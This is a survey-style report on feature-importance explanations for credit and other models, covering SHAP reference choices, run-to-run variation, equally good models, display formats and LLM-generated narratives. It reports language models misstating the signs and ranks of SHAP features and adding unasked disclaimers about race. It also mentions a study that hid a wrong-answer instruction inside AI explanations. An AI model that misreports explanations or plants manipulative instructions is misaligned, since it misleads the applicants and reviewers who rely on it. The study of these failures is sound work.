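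The average score of 72 has the same problem, because everyone in the group scores 95, 80, 65 or 50. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) interprets Shapley values as explaining why the model gave this output rather than its average output, and notes that there may be no possible case with that average output. An applicant who wants to know how she differs from someone who got the loan may therefore learn more from comparisons with one or two real applicants than from a comparison with the average.

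Merrick and Taly show how the make-up of a reference group can distort a comparison between features. In their example, a removal firm's model recommends only men who are good at lifting, and the candidate is one. Both features are equally necessary for the recommendation, but nine in ten applicants are men and only half are good at lifting. With all applicants as the reference, being a man gets 0.05 and being a good lifter gets 0.45. If the reference gives every combination of features the same weight, each feature gets 0.375.

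The score of 0.05 could falsely reassure someone checking the model for sex discrimination. The model rejects every woman, but the score is small because most applicants are men. If the comparison group included only women who lift well, the explanation would attribute the whole difference to sex.

The outcomes of the people in a reference group can affect an explanation as much as their features do. *Do not explain without context* (2021) considers a borrower who later defaulted but whose risk, as predicted by a credit-scoring model, was close to the median. It computes SHAP values for this borrower against all applicants, against people who defaulted, and against people who repaid. The importance of the features changes with the group. The results against all applicants resemble those against people who repaid, because most borrowers in the data repay, so "all applicants" is not a neutral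 reference here.

A calculation can also fill in the features it leaves out in several ways. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions of the Shapley value that fill them in differently, using five datasets that include credit and fraud. Some versions set a missing feature to zero or to its mean, while others draw it from the data. The researchers used the same approximation technique for all eight, so that any differences would come from the definitions and not the software. Two versions that draw missing values from the data, regardless of the known features, gave similar rankings. Setting missing features to zero gave rankings that did not match those of the data-based versions.

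Explanations therefore depend on the reference because different references answer different questions. An applicant asking why she was refused when her neighbour was approved needs a different reference from a regulator asking what sets refused applicants apart. Both can get correct answers if the lender states the reference. A lender that leaves it out can pick whichever reference makes an awkward feature look unimportant.

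### Running the same method twice

Even a fixed question can get different answers if the software uses random samples. To save time, SHAP programs often compare a case with a random sample of the data. Suppose the lender draws 100 of its other applicants for the comparison with the average. Low income will always contribute 20 points, since none of the other applicants has a low income. On average, late payments contribute 12 points and savings 10, but both figures vary with the sample. If late payments and savings are unrelated among these applicants, savings will contribute more than late payments in about one sample in ten.

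Hwang and colleagues use the term "explanation multiplicity" for cases where one explanation method gives substantially different results when rerun on the same query. They studied two sources of randomness, training the model and explaining it, and gave each its own seed, a number that sets the starting point of a random-number generator. To measure the effect of training, they retrained the model with different seeds and kept the explainer's settings the same. To measure the effect of the explainer, they kept the same trained model and drew new reference samples. Each test had five runs, which gave ten pairs of explanations to compare for every case.

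They used five kinds of model, from a single decision tree to FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. The reference samples usually had 100 records, a size common in SHAP's own tutorials. The table shows how often two runs on the same trained FT-Transformer put different features in the top three, regardless of order.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Records | Features | Pairs of runs with different top-three features |
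|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Credit risk | 988 | 16 | 28% |
| Diabetes | Onset of diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% |
| ACS Income | Income above $50,000 | 45,960 | 8 | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Serious payment trouble within two years | 45,000 | 10 | 49% |

A more traditional measure does not show this. The researchers also treated the scores as coordinates and calculated the ordinary geometric distance between each pair of explanations. They compared it with the distance expected if two runs divided a fixed amount of importance among the features partly at random. The share of pairs farther apart than that rounded to 0 percent on every dataset.

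Both results are correct. Suppose one run gives four features scores of 0.080, 0.060, 0.041 and 0.040, and the next run swaps the last two scores. The distance between the runs is only about 0.0014, but a different feature is now third. Someone who reads all four scores will see hardly any change, while one of the reasons will be different for someone who receives only a list of the top three.

First place can change as well as third. For each case, Hwang and colleagues identified the feature with the highest average importance across the five runs. That feature came first in about 96 to 97 percent of individual runs on German Credit and Diabetes, but in only 70.2 percent on Give Me Some Credit. For about two thirds of the borrowers in that last dataset, the five runs did not all rank the same feature first.

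These figures are for one neural network and one way of drawing the sample, so they are not a general error rate for SHAP. But the top features can change between runs even when the model's prediction is confident. For one German Credit applicant, FT-Transformer gave a 94 percent probability of bad credit risk, yet no two runs had the same top three features. One feature, the number of existing credits, ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. This applicant was unusual. In the typical German Credit case, the same three features were in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

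The study can't always separate the effect of the reference sample from other randomness. SHAP programs may also sample which combinations of features to test, and the seed did not fully control this. German Credit's 16 features have 65,536 combinations, of which the program tested at most 1,024. Give Me Some Credit has only 1,024 combinations, so the choice of reference records is the more likely cause of differing explanations for that dataset.

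If the intended reference is the whole dataset, the variation between samples is noise. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that a new sample changes the quantity that the program calculates, so each result could be considered correct for its own sample. But the applicant did not ask how she compares with 100 randomly chosen people.

### Equally good models

So far the lender's model has stayed the same. Now suppose the lender had considered a second scorecard, which deducts 20 points for late payments and 30 for low income but is otherwise identical to the first. If most people with one of these problems also have the other, the two scorecards give most applicants the same score and may predict defaults about equally well.

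The applicant scores 30 on both scorecards and is refused either way. On the first, she loses the most points for late payments, and clearing them up would be enough for approval. On the second, she loses the most points for low income, and a higher income would be enough. The scorecards can also lead to different decisions. Someone with late payments, low savings and a short time in the job is refused with a score of 50 on the first but approved with 60 on the second.

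Models that perform about equally well can still differ in other respects, such as their predictions or explanations. This is called model multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting but coherent accounts of the same event. A group of similarly good models is called a Rashomon set. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) places two models in the same set if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance on every chosen measure of performance. The two models exhibit multiplicity if they also differ by more than a chosen amount in some other respect.

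People choose both the tolerance and the data on which to compare the models. Heilmann and colleagues study organisations that train a model together without sharing their records. Two models can perform equally well on the combined results but differently at one organisation. A bank with unusual customers might therefore reject a model that the group considers as good as any other.

A researcher can report the range of a feature's importance scores over all the good models instead of a single score. Fisher and colleagues call this range model class reliance when the score is model reliance, the ratio based on scrambling a feature. Suppose the range is 1.4 to 2.1 for late payments and 1 to 1.6 for income. Then every good model relies on late payments, but at least one does not rely on income. A researcher who looked only at a model with a reliance of 1.6 on income would not learn that another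 good model does not need it.

A related measure, the Rashomon importance distribution, also accounts for random variation in the data. It resamples the dataset many times, finds the good models for each version, and shows how a feature's importance varies across all of them. Finding every good model is feasible for some simple types, such as small decision trees, but not for neural networks. Researchers usually retrain a network many times and keep the runs that perform well. This covers only some of the possible models, so the range of importance values they find may be too narrow.

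Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, did this on a large scale with medical images. For each of 20 combinations of dataset and network type, they trained a group of 50 networks that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. All but two of the 1,000 networks were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best network in their group. Yet at least two networks in a group gave different diagnoses for 1.2 to 50 percent of the images, depending on the combination.

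Models can be indistinguishable in a test without being equally good. On breast ultrasound images, accuracy differed by up to 16 percent between networks of the same type, yet the test could not distinguish them. With more test images, some of these networks might have proved worse than others. The study measured only predictions and did not measure feature importance.

Hwang and colleagues found that on the two small datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than drawing a new reference sample did. On the two large datasets, drawing a new reference sample changed them more. Hwang and colleagues think this is because models vary more when there is less data to learn from.

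The lender used only one scorecard, so a range across possible scorecards doesn't explain the refusal to the applicant. If that scorecard deducted 30 points for late payments, she lost 30 points for them, whatever other scorecards would have deducted. The range is more useful for contesting the decision, because the lender can't defend a refusal on accuracy alone if an equally accurate scorecard would have approved the applicant. It is also useful to a researcher who wants to know whether income is needed to predict defaults at all, which can't be determined from a single model.

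### The cost of a single answer

The most direct way to reduce noise is to use larger samples. In the loan example, with 1,600 reference records instead of 100, savings would almost never rank above late payments. When Hwang and colleagues made the same increase on Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top-three features fell from 49 to 19 percent. Using the whole training set removed almost all the differences on Diabetes, but some remained on German Credit because the program still sampled combinations of features.

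The drawback is computing time. Explaining 9,000 cases from Give Me Some Credit with 100 reference records took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, and the number of model runs grows with the number of reference records. This matters little for a lender with a few refusals to explain, but it is a serious problem for a system that has to explain each decision immediately.

Another option, which takes less computation, is to choose the records more carefully. Hwang and colleagues tested a method that picks 100 records to resemble the full dataset. On Give Me Some Credit, the most important feature still differed between two runs 32 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for random samples.

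Another method, K-Means, groups similar records into clusters and uses one representative of each. It gave nearly the same explanation every time, but that explanation often differed from the one the full dataset gives. For a decision tree trained on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-data result in 89 percent of comparisons, compared with 6 percent for random samples. Someone who checked the explanations only by rerunning them would prefer K-Means, even though the random samples were usually closer to the full-data result.

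Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the results of several runs, including the range of each feature's rank. This makes the noise visible but the explanation longer. Averaging the runs keeps the explanation short and is a sound way to reduce noise, as long as all the runs estimate the same quantity.

Averaging is harder to justify when the explanations differ for other reasons. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, combine all of a decision's minimal sufficient reasons into one score per feature. They point out that a person who sees only one sufficient reason cannot tell whether the features missing from it played any role. They propose three scores:

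- The Holler-Packel index counts the sufficient reasons that contain a feature.
- The Deegan-Packel index also counts them, but divides each reason's weight equally among its features.
- The responsibility index looks only at the smallest reason that contains the feature and gives it 1 divided by the size of that reason.

For the loan refusal, the Holler-Packel index gives late payments a score of 2, and income and savings 1 each. The Deegan-Packel index gives them 1, ½ and ½, and the responsibility index gives all three ½. Late payments are therefore twice as important as income on the first two indices and equally important on the third. Biradar and colleagues prove that each index is the only one that satisfies its own list of properties, so choosing an index means choosing which properties to require.

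When the pass mark rises from 60 to 75, the applicant needs different repairs, but the Deegan-Packel scores stay the same, as do the Shapley values for the decision. The other two indices change, but she still can't tell from them which repairs would be enough.

Audemard and colleagues suggest a summary that avoids some of this by listing the relevant features and marking as necessary those that belong to every sufficient reason. Here, income, savings and late payments are all relevant, but only late payments are necessary. For a decision tree, a computer can find the relevant and necessary features quickly, even when the full list of reasons is too long to produce. The summary does not imply more precision than it has, but it does not show that income and savings are alternatives.

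Averaging over models can produce an explanation that is false of all of them. The average of the two scorecards deducts 25 points each for late payments and low income. No single repair gets the applicant the loan on that average scorecard, but each real scorecard has one that does. Time in the job never changes a decision on either real scorecard, but it can on the average one. Clearing up the late payments would bring her to 55 points there, and a longer time in the job would add the 5 she still needs.

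A lender could instead make the models agree before explaining their predictions. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) repeatedly find the two models that disagree most, use held-out data to see which is less accurate where they disagree, and correct that model's predictions. Together with two other kinds of correction, this greatly reduced disagreement while accuracy stayed competitive. They suggest training one simple model afterward to imitate the corrected predictions.

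This benefits people by making decisions more consistent, but it doesn't settle which features matter. The two scorecards already give the applicant the same score of 30, so there is nothing to reconcile, but her most important feature is different in each. With the simple model, the lender has only one set of deductions to explain, but another simple model might have imitated the predictions equally well with different deductions.

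Agreeing on a standard version of the Shapley value would also reduce the variety of explanations, if there were a good way to choose one. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that no version did best on all the usual technical measures. They also had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, complete 3,735 case reviews, some with explanations and some without. No version reliably made the reviewers more accurate, though several made them more confident. The technical measures did not predict which explanations people would find clear, so they are a poor basis for choosing a standard.

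Attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP also often disagree. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent this by changing the model. They trained neural networks both to be accurate and to make two attribution methods agree, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. A setting controls how much weight training gives to agreement.

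Agreement improved even between methods that the training did not use. On a dataset of California house prices, LIME and a smoothed version of gradients ordered pairs of features the same way 56 percent of the time after ordinary training and 79 percent after consensus training. On a dataset about electricity, agreement rose while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The researchers also added meaningless random features to check that the explanations were still informative. On the electricity data, LIME put at least one of these in its top five in 9.1 percent of cases after consensus training, compared with 11.8 percent after ordinary training.

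The networks also became more like linear models, in which each feature has the same effect across all inputs, so attribution methods have less room to differ. Linearity does not fully explain the improved agreement, since another technique made the networks similarly linear but hardly improved agreement. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test whether people make better judgements with the new explanations.

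Consensus training is reasonable for a developer who can still choose the model and would accept slightly lower accuracy. It cannot explain a decision an existing model has already made, because it replaces that model. Even if methods agreed perfectly, there would still be more than one explanation. LIME and SHAP already agree on the loan scorecard when they use the same reference, but the applicant still has two ways to get the loan, and low income still ranks first when the lender compares her with its average applicant.

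## How importance is shown in charts, highlighted text and sentences

After choosing a method and a reference, a lender has a list of numbers and must decide how to present them to the applicant. A display can show each number's sign (whether the feature raised or lowered the score), size, rank and uncertainty, but most displays show only some of these.

### One refusal in eight displays

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) studies the charts that popular explanation tools produce. The table includes six of these charts, along with a plain ranked list and highlighted text.

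| Display | Sign | Size | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked list | Not shown | Not shown | Place in the list |
| Bar chart (LIME) | Side and colour of the bar | Length of the bar | Top to bottom |
| Waterfall plot (SHAP) | Direction and colour of the bar | Length of the bar | Largest at the top |
| Force plot (SHAP) | Side of the prediction, colour | Length of the section | Largest nearest the prediction |
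| Coloured table (ELI5) | Green or red | Depth of colour, printed number | Largest positive first, largest negative last |
| Response curves (Ceteris-Paribus profiles) | Whether the curve rises or falls | How far the curve moves | Not shown |
| Rule (Anchors) | The decision the rule leads to | Not shown | Not shown |
| Highlighted words | Colour, if there are two | Depth of colour | Only by comparing shades |

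A ranked list of the applicant's shortcomings has late payments first, then income, savings and time in the job. The list would be the same if the deductions were 30, 29, 28 and 27 instead of 30, 20, 15 and 5, but a bar chart would make the difference obvious.

A waterfall plot joins the bars end to end, from the base value, which is the output for the reference, to the prediction. The smallest contribution is at the bottom, but this order is only a drawing convention. If the reference is a spotless record, time in the job takes the applicant's score from 100 to 95, savings take it to 80, income to 60 and late payments to 30. If the lender also draws a line at the pass mark of 60, only the bar for late payments goes below it, so late payments seem to be the reason she was refused. With the largest bar first, late payments would take her score to 70 and income would take it to 50, so her income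 would seem to be the reason.

A force plot shows the same contributions in a single strip, starting from the prediction. The coloured table puts the largest negative contribution last. All of the applicant's contributions are negative, so her most important feature is in the bottom row.

These charts have the same limits as the scores they display. They give one amount per feature, so they can't show that income and savings change the decision only in combination. Without the pass mark, they also don't show whether clearing up the late payments would be enough to change the decision.

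Response curves come closer to answering her question. Each curve shows what the score would be if only one feature changed. Her income curve is flat at 30 until the lender's cut-off, where it jumps to 50, and her late-payments curve goes from 30 to 60. With the pass mark drawn in, she can see that clearing up the late payments is the only single change that would be enough. The curves don't show that changing her income and savings together would bring her to 65, because each one holds the other features fixed.

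The Anchors display gives a rule, such as "applicants with late payments and low income are refused", and the share of cases in which the rule holds. It also shows examples that meet or break the rule. Like any rule, it doesn't show how much each feature matters, and it doesn't show the applicant what would get her the loan.

None of these displays normally shows how uncertain an importance score is. LIME's chart includes the probability of each outcome, but that describes the prediction, not the importance scores. In the comparison with the average applicant, the 12-point bar for late payments looks precise, although it averages zeros and thirties. A thin line across the bar could show that range.

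### What people can read from the charts

Kaufman and colleagues collected 26 visualisations from 20 tools and coded each on 27 yes-or-no dimensions. These include whether colour shows the direction of a feature's effect, whether the display states effects explicitly, and whether it gives a base value. They then ran online surveys with 818 people, most of them with little or no knowledge of machine learning.

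In the first six surveys, 438 people each saw one of the six tool displays for seven loan applicants. The model used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex, and favoured men. Two of the applicants differed only in sex, and the model recommended a loan for only one of them.

The tools normally compute importance in different ways, so comparing them directly would mix the effect of the display with the effect of the numbers. Kaufman and colleagues therefore gave every display the same feature ranking and contribution values for each applicant. They asked participants whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power, and which features counted for or against approval. The comprehension score is the number of correct answers across all seven applicants.

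| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME bar chart | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 coloured table | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Response curves | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors rule | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

Displays that explicitly show the size and direction of each effect averaged 38.97, compared with 23.46 for the two that require readers to infer them, response curves and rules.

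Part of this gap arises because two of the three questions are about importance, which response curves and rules are not designed to show, as Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge for the curves. They did not ask what would happen if an applicant worked longer hours, which a response curve, unlike a bar chart, shows directly. The scores therefore show which displays are good for reading importance, but they don't establish which ones explain a decision best.

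A follow-up experiment gives cleaner evidence because both groups saw the same response curves. One group also saw the effects stated in numbers when they moved the mouse over a feature. Stating the effects this way raised comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations.

People were poor judges of their own understanding. Their ratings of how well they understood the model correlated with their actual scores at only 0.33, and so explained about a tenth of the variation. A lender that asks applicants whether its explanation was clear will not learn much about whether they understood it.

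When asked which parts of the display helped them understand the model, 186 people mentioned colour and only 16 mentioned the base value. Fifty-two listed the base value among the least helpful parts. This is a problem for attribution methods, because the base value is the only part of a waterfall plot that shows what the contributions are measured against. Some people also found it confusing that SHAP uses red for features that raise the output and blue for those that lower it.

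### Better comprehension and less trust

Participants who understood the model better tended to trust it less (correlation −0.28). Kaufman and colleagues traced this to perceived bias. Those with better comprehension tended to see more bias in the model, and those who saw more bias tended to trust it much less. Once the researchers controlled for perceived bias, comprehension had no significant effect on trust. The mouse-over experiment supports this explanation, because stating the effects raised perceived bias by 0.22 standard deviations and lowered trust by 0.26.

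A second experiment changed the model and kept the display the same. The original model approved 24 percent of men and 1.4 percent of women in a test set. The researchers trained a replacement to approve similar shares of men and women, and of older and younger people, which reduced accuracy slightly, from 81.4 percent to 79.0. People who saw the fairer model perceived 0.33 standard deviations less bias and trusted the model 0.44 standard deviations more. A clear display therefore lowers trust in a model that people have reason to distrust, not in models generally.

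In the third experiment, both groups saw the biased model, but one display included response curves on mouse-over and the other was stripped down, without axes. The more detailed display lowered perceived bias by 0.27 standard deviations and raised trust by 0.20, with almost no change in comprehension. A lender could use such a display to make a biased model look fairer without stating anything false.

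Perceiving bias is not quite the same as detecting it. Bias against women is well known, and some people called even the fairer model discriminatory simply because they saw sex on the list of features. A feature that stands in for sex, such as a job title, would be harder to notice. People also trusted the model much more when they thought it would give them a loan.

### Highlighted words

When the input is text, explanations usually colour each word by its importance. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues tested whether people read the colours as intended in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022). They showed 50 online workers 150 sentences from English reviews, with words in various shades of red. The workers rated, from 1 to 7, how important they thought one word in each sentence was to the model.

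The shades were random, so a word's colour was unrelated to its length or meaning. If people had based their ratings on colour alone, no other property of the word would have predicted them. To find out which properties predicted the ratings, the researchers fitted a statistical model to about 7,400 of them, allowing for differences between workers and between sentences.

Colour had by far the largest effect, so people mostly read the display correctly. But at the same depth of colour, several other things changed the ratings:

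- Longer words got higher ratings, up to a length of about eight letters. Schuff and colleagues suggest that this is because a longer word has a larger coloured area.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- A word seemed less important when other words in the sentence had deeper colours.
- Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning got higher ratings.
- Ratings crept up as the workers progressed through the sentences.

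The effect of a word's meaning suggests that people mixed the model's judgement with their own. One worker rated a red full stop 3 because they saw no reason for it to matter. But random colours often highlight words that no sensible model would use, which may have encouraged people to second-guess the highlighting.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study twice, first with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 people and colours based on Integrated Gradients scores from a real model. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies, but most of the other effects appeared in only one or two.

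The last study also tested two remedies. One replaced the colours with a small bar for each word, all of the same width, which removed the effect of word length. The other used the results of the first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, and made their colours lighter or darker to compensate. This stopped the ratings from rising over time but distorted the effect of word length in a new way. Most of the other effects remained under both remedies.

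Neighbouring words also affect how people interpret highlighted words. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 100 people rated words in 150 Wikipedia sentences. Of these people, 64 saw random colours and 36 saw colours based on SHAP values. The researchers compared words that form a phrase with their neighbour, such as "New York", with words that are only adjacent.

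When the colours were random, readers rated the second word of a phrase closer to the first word's shade, provided the second had a medium shade. If a lender highlights "late payments" with a dark "late" and a medium "payments", readers will tend to overrate "payments". Unrelated neighbours had the opposite effect, so a word seemed less important beside a darker one. With SHAP values, Jacovi and colleagues also found both kinds of effect, but they came from the word on the right within a phrase. This difference makes it hard to design a general correction. Giving the whole phrase one score and one colour would at least avoid the problem within phrases.

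### Adding weights to a counterfactual

A loan applicant may hear that she would have got the loan with a higher income and more savings. This counterfactual presents the two changes as equally important. *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens, 2023) describes this as a drawback, along with the lack of charts for counterfactuals.

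The changes are equally important to the decision, because leaving out any one of them means a refusal. Whatever order they are made in, the last one brings approval, and each is last equally often across all the orders. Their Shapley values for the decision are therefore 1/2 each if there are two changes and 1/3 each if there are three. Any difference in weight must come from the score.

Meulemeester and colleagues propose two ways to calculate such weights. The greedy method makes the changes one at a time, always choosing the one that raises the score most, and credits each change with the rise it produced. CounterShapley calculates Shapley values for the changes. Unlike ordinary SHAP values, these weights are measured from the applicant's own score instead of an average, and they cover only the features in the counterfactual. In the loan example, both methods give income 20 points and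 savings 15, or 57 and 43 percent of the improvement.

The methods can disagree when the effect of changing one feature depends on the others. In one of the paper's examples, a loan applicant would be approved with a different age, salary, sex and state. The greedy method changes sex first, which raises the score only a little, and changing salary later raises it the most. CounterShapley gives sex 40.6 percent of the credit and salary 23.2 percent, because salary has its large effect only after sex and state have changed.

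Each of the three charts in the paper shows something different:

- The greedy chart is a staircase that climbs from the current score past a line at the threshold. For this report's applicant, the steps are at 30, 50 and 65, and the line is at 60.
- The CounterShapley chart is a single strip divided according to the percentages.
- The constellation chart has a dot for every combination of changes, placed according to its score. The applicant's dots are at 45 for savings, 50 for income and 65 for both.

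The strip is the easiest to read but the most likely to mislead. An applicant who sees that income accounts for 57 percent may try to raise only her income, which would not get her the loan. The constellation chart shows that neither change is enough without the other, and it would also show whether a counterfactual contained an unnecessary change. But it gets crowded quickly, since four changes produce 15 combinations. It also covers only one counterfactual, so it would not show her that clearing up the late payments is another way to get the loan.

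### From numbers to sentences

The simplest way to put importance into words is with a template. A lender could fill in the blanks in "Your ___ lowered your score by ___ points". *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) describes such a procedure, which calculates SHAP values for a case and then turns the features into text one by one.

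Phrases such as "mainly because" also need a rule. Suppose the lender uses "mainly" for any feature that accounts for more than half of the total importance. It would then use the word for late payments if it measured importance on the decision (two thirds), but not if it measured importance on the score (43 percent). The applicant could not tell from the sentence which measure the lender had used.

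Rounding can also hide what a number means. In *From Feature Importance to Natural Language Explanations Using LLMs with RAG*, Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2024) convert importance to whole numbers from 0 to 10 because people find fractions harder to process. A language model then answers questions based on these numbers. The features are things visible in a street scene, such as cars and trees. The researchers remove each feature in turn, then give 10 to the one whose removal leaves the prediction least likely and 0 to the one whose removal leaves it most likely.

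In one example, a model gives a scene a 52 percent probability of being a parking lot. Removing the cars lowers the probability to 17 percent, so cars get an importance score of 10. Removing the driveways raises it to 76 percent, so driveways get 0, although they counted strongly against the prediction. Removing the traffic sign leaves it at 52 percent, yet the sign gets 4. A reader or language model that takes 0 to mean "no effect" will wrongly conclude that the driveways had no effect and that the sign had some.

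Many researchers now have language models write the whole explanation. The prompt typically contains the person's feature values, the prediction, a ranked list of the top few SHAP values and an explanation of what SHAP values mean. The narratives express rank through phrases like "the most influential factor" and "the second most important". They also usually mention features in order of importance (He and Martens, 2026, *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*). They often don't convey how much each feature matters, since the second most important feature may be nearly as important as the first or much less important.

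Readers seem to get more from such narratives than from raw numbers. In a credit-scoring test in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens and colleagues, 2023), people answered comprehension questions correctly significantly more often with a narrative than with SHAP values alone. Over 90 percent of the members of the public surveyed also found the narratives convincing, which is an advantage only if the narratives are accurate.

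In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) developed automatic checks for this. A language model extracts each feature's stated rank, sign and value from a narrative, and a program compares them with the original SHAP table. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) used this approach on five language models. Each model explained 400 unfavourable predictions about credit, jobs and education, based on the three features with the largest SHAP values.

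| Language model | Correct values | Correct signs | Correct ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

The two most expensive models were the most accurate, so the worst results reflect the limits of cheap models more than those of narration itself. But even the best model got about one rank in 13 wrong, and applicants are more likely to remember rank than any other part of the explanation.

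Most of the sign errors were what Van den Bulck and colleagues call plausible falsehoods, in which the model presents a feature that helped the person as a reason for the refusal because that sounds more sensible. In a dataset of German credit applicants, for example, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favor, although it sounds like a reason for refusal. The two small models presented more than half of all helpful features as reasons for refusal, compared with 3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

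These errors can affect some groups more than others. In a dataset of Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience always counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, so the narratives gave the right sign for the most important feature for only 37 percent of women, compared with 70 percent of men. Hiding people's sex from the language model would not solve this, because the errors come from the experience values.

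Accurate models can produce a different kind of disparity. In 38 percent of its explanations of law-school rejections for non-white applicants, and 12 percent of those for white applicants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a statement that race and gender had played no role. The explanations were limited to 250 words, so these statements left less room to explain the rejection. Explanations with such a statement mentioned 10.7 percent of the features outside the top three, compared with 23.6 percent for those without one.

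Checking narratives against the SHAP values and rewriting them helps make them more faithful. He and Martens built a system in which one language model writes the narrative, a second extracts its claims, and a program reports any mismatch with the SHAP table so that the first model can correct it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, three rounds reduced the number of unfaithful narratives by 90 percent. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system for clinical predictions, instead measured the share of total SHAP importance that its narratives covered, which was 94 percent.

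None of these checks covers the strength of the wording. One narrative in Van den Bulck and colleagues' study describes a requested loan period as "dramatically longer" than average. A narrative could call the applicant's short time in the job a serious problem and still pass, as long as the value and sign were right and the feature came fourth. A template that ties each phrase to fixed thresholds avoids this weakness, though it is duller to read.

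### The same content in different formats

Whether an explanation is a chart or text may matter less than its content. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) had 213 people adjust the settings of a simulated egg cooker. Explanations of which settings to change were shown as a bar chart to a third of the participants, as rules to a third and as text to a third. Participants cooked 54 percent of the eggs perfectly with an explanation and 29 percent without. Success, number of attempts, perceived understanding and trust did not differ significantly between the formats.

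The comparison between formats is more reliable than the overall improvement. Everyone first did the task without explanations, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The advice was also about how to tune a machine, not why a model made a prediction. Still, the result fits Kaufman and colleagues' finding that comprehension scores were similar for the four displays that state each effect and far lower for the two that do not.

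However, in a study of 30 people, *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) found that participants preferred explanations in words to maps of feature importance, and also performed better with the explanations in words. They made more consecutive mistakes with either of these formats than with decision trees, which they liked least. People who favoured a particular format did not do best with it, so letting users pick their preferred format would not necessarily help them.

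In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found that the format of an explanation can affect how persuasive it is. They asked 283 people to predict whether university students would drop out. After an initial choice, each person saw an AI suggestion, which was right in 11 of 15 cases, and could then change their answer. Some people saw no explanation, and the others saw feature importance shown as highlighting in the data table, as a bar chart or as text.

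Compared with no explanation, people spent 1.9 times as long on their final choice with highlighting, 3.2 times as long with the bar chart and 4 times as long with the text. When the AI disagreed with them, the bar chart raised the odds of changing their answer almost fivefold and the text more than sixfold, while highlighting had no significant effect. Some of the extra time was spent reading, but many people did not read closely. Of those who got an explanation with a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, 87 percent missed it. However, the AI agreed with their first choice in that case, so they had little reason to read on.

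The more persuasive formats showed little sign of helping people judge the AI's advice. Among people with no experience of AI who saw the text, 77 percent switched to the AI's answer when it was right and 73 percent switched when it was wrong. Spillner and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and the breakdown by experience is only descriptive.

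## What readers infer that the explanation does not say

People can read a chart or a sentence correctly and still conclude more from it than it contains. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that she would have got the loan with a higher income and more savings. This is true and gives her one way to qualify, but it doesn't show how much each shortcoming counted against her or whether there are other ways to qualify. Late payments counted most, both for her score and for the decision, but she may wrongly assume that the lender mentioned income and savings because they mattered most.

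A loan applicant who wrongly infers that her late payments hardly mattered has little reason to check whether the lender recorded them correctly. If they are an error in the lender's files, correcting it would get her approved, so she could miss out on the loan because she misread the explanation.

She could safely draw the weaker conclusion that each feature in the counterfactual matters to the decision in at least some combination with others, as long as the counterfactual contains no unnecessary changes. That rules out a feature like time in the job, but it doesn't show that income or savings matters more than any other feature that affects the decision.

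### Recognising what is missing

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. The researchers recruited 200 people in the UK, 79 percent of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw explanations of a model that uses seven features, such as glucose level, age and body mass index, to predict whether someone has a high risk of a disease. For about half of them, the model was a logistic regression, which gives each feature a fixed weight, and for the rest it was a decision tree. Both models are simple enough for the researchers to check that every explanation was true, so a faulty explanation could not have caused any misunderstanding.

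Each participant saw four types of explanation in random order:

- a bar chart of each feature's global importance
- a decision surface, which is a map of how one person's prediction changes as two features vary and the others stay fixed
- a counterfactual in words
- the structure of the model itself, as a tree diagram or as an equation with a table of weights.

Each explanation concerned a different person and a different disease, to keep participants from combining what they learned.

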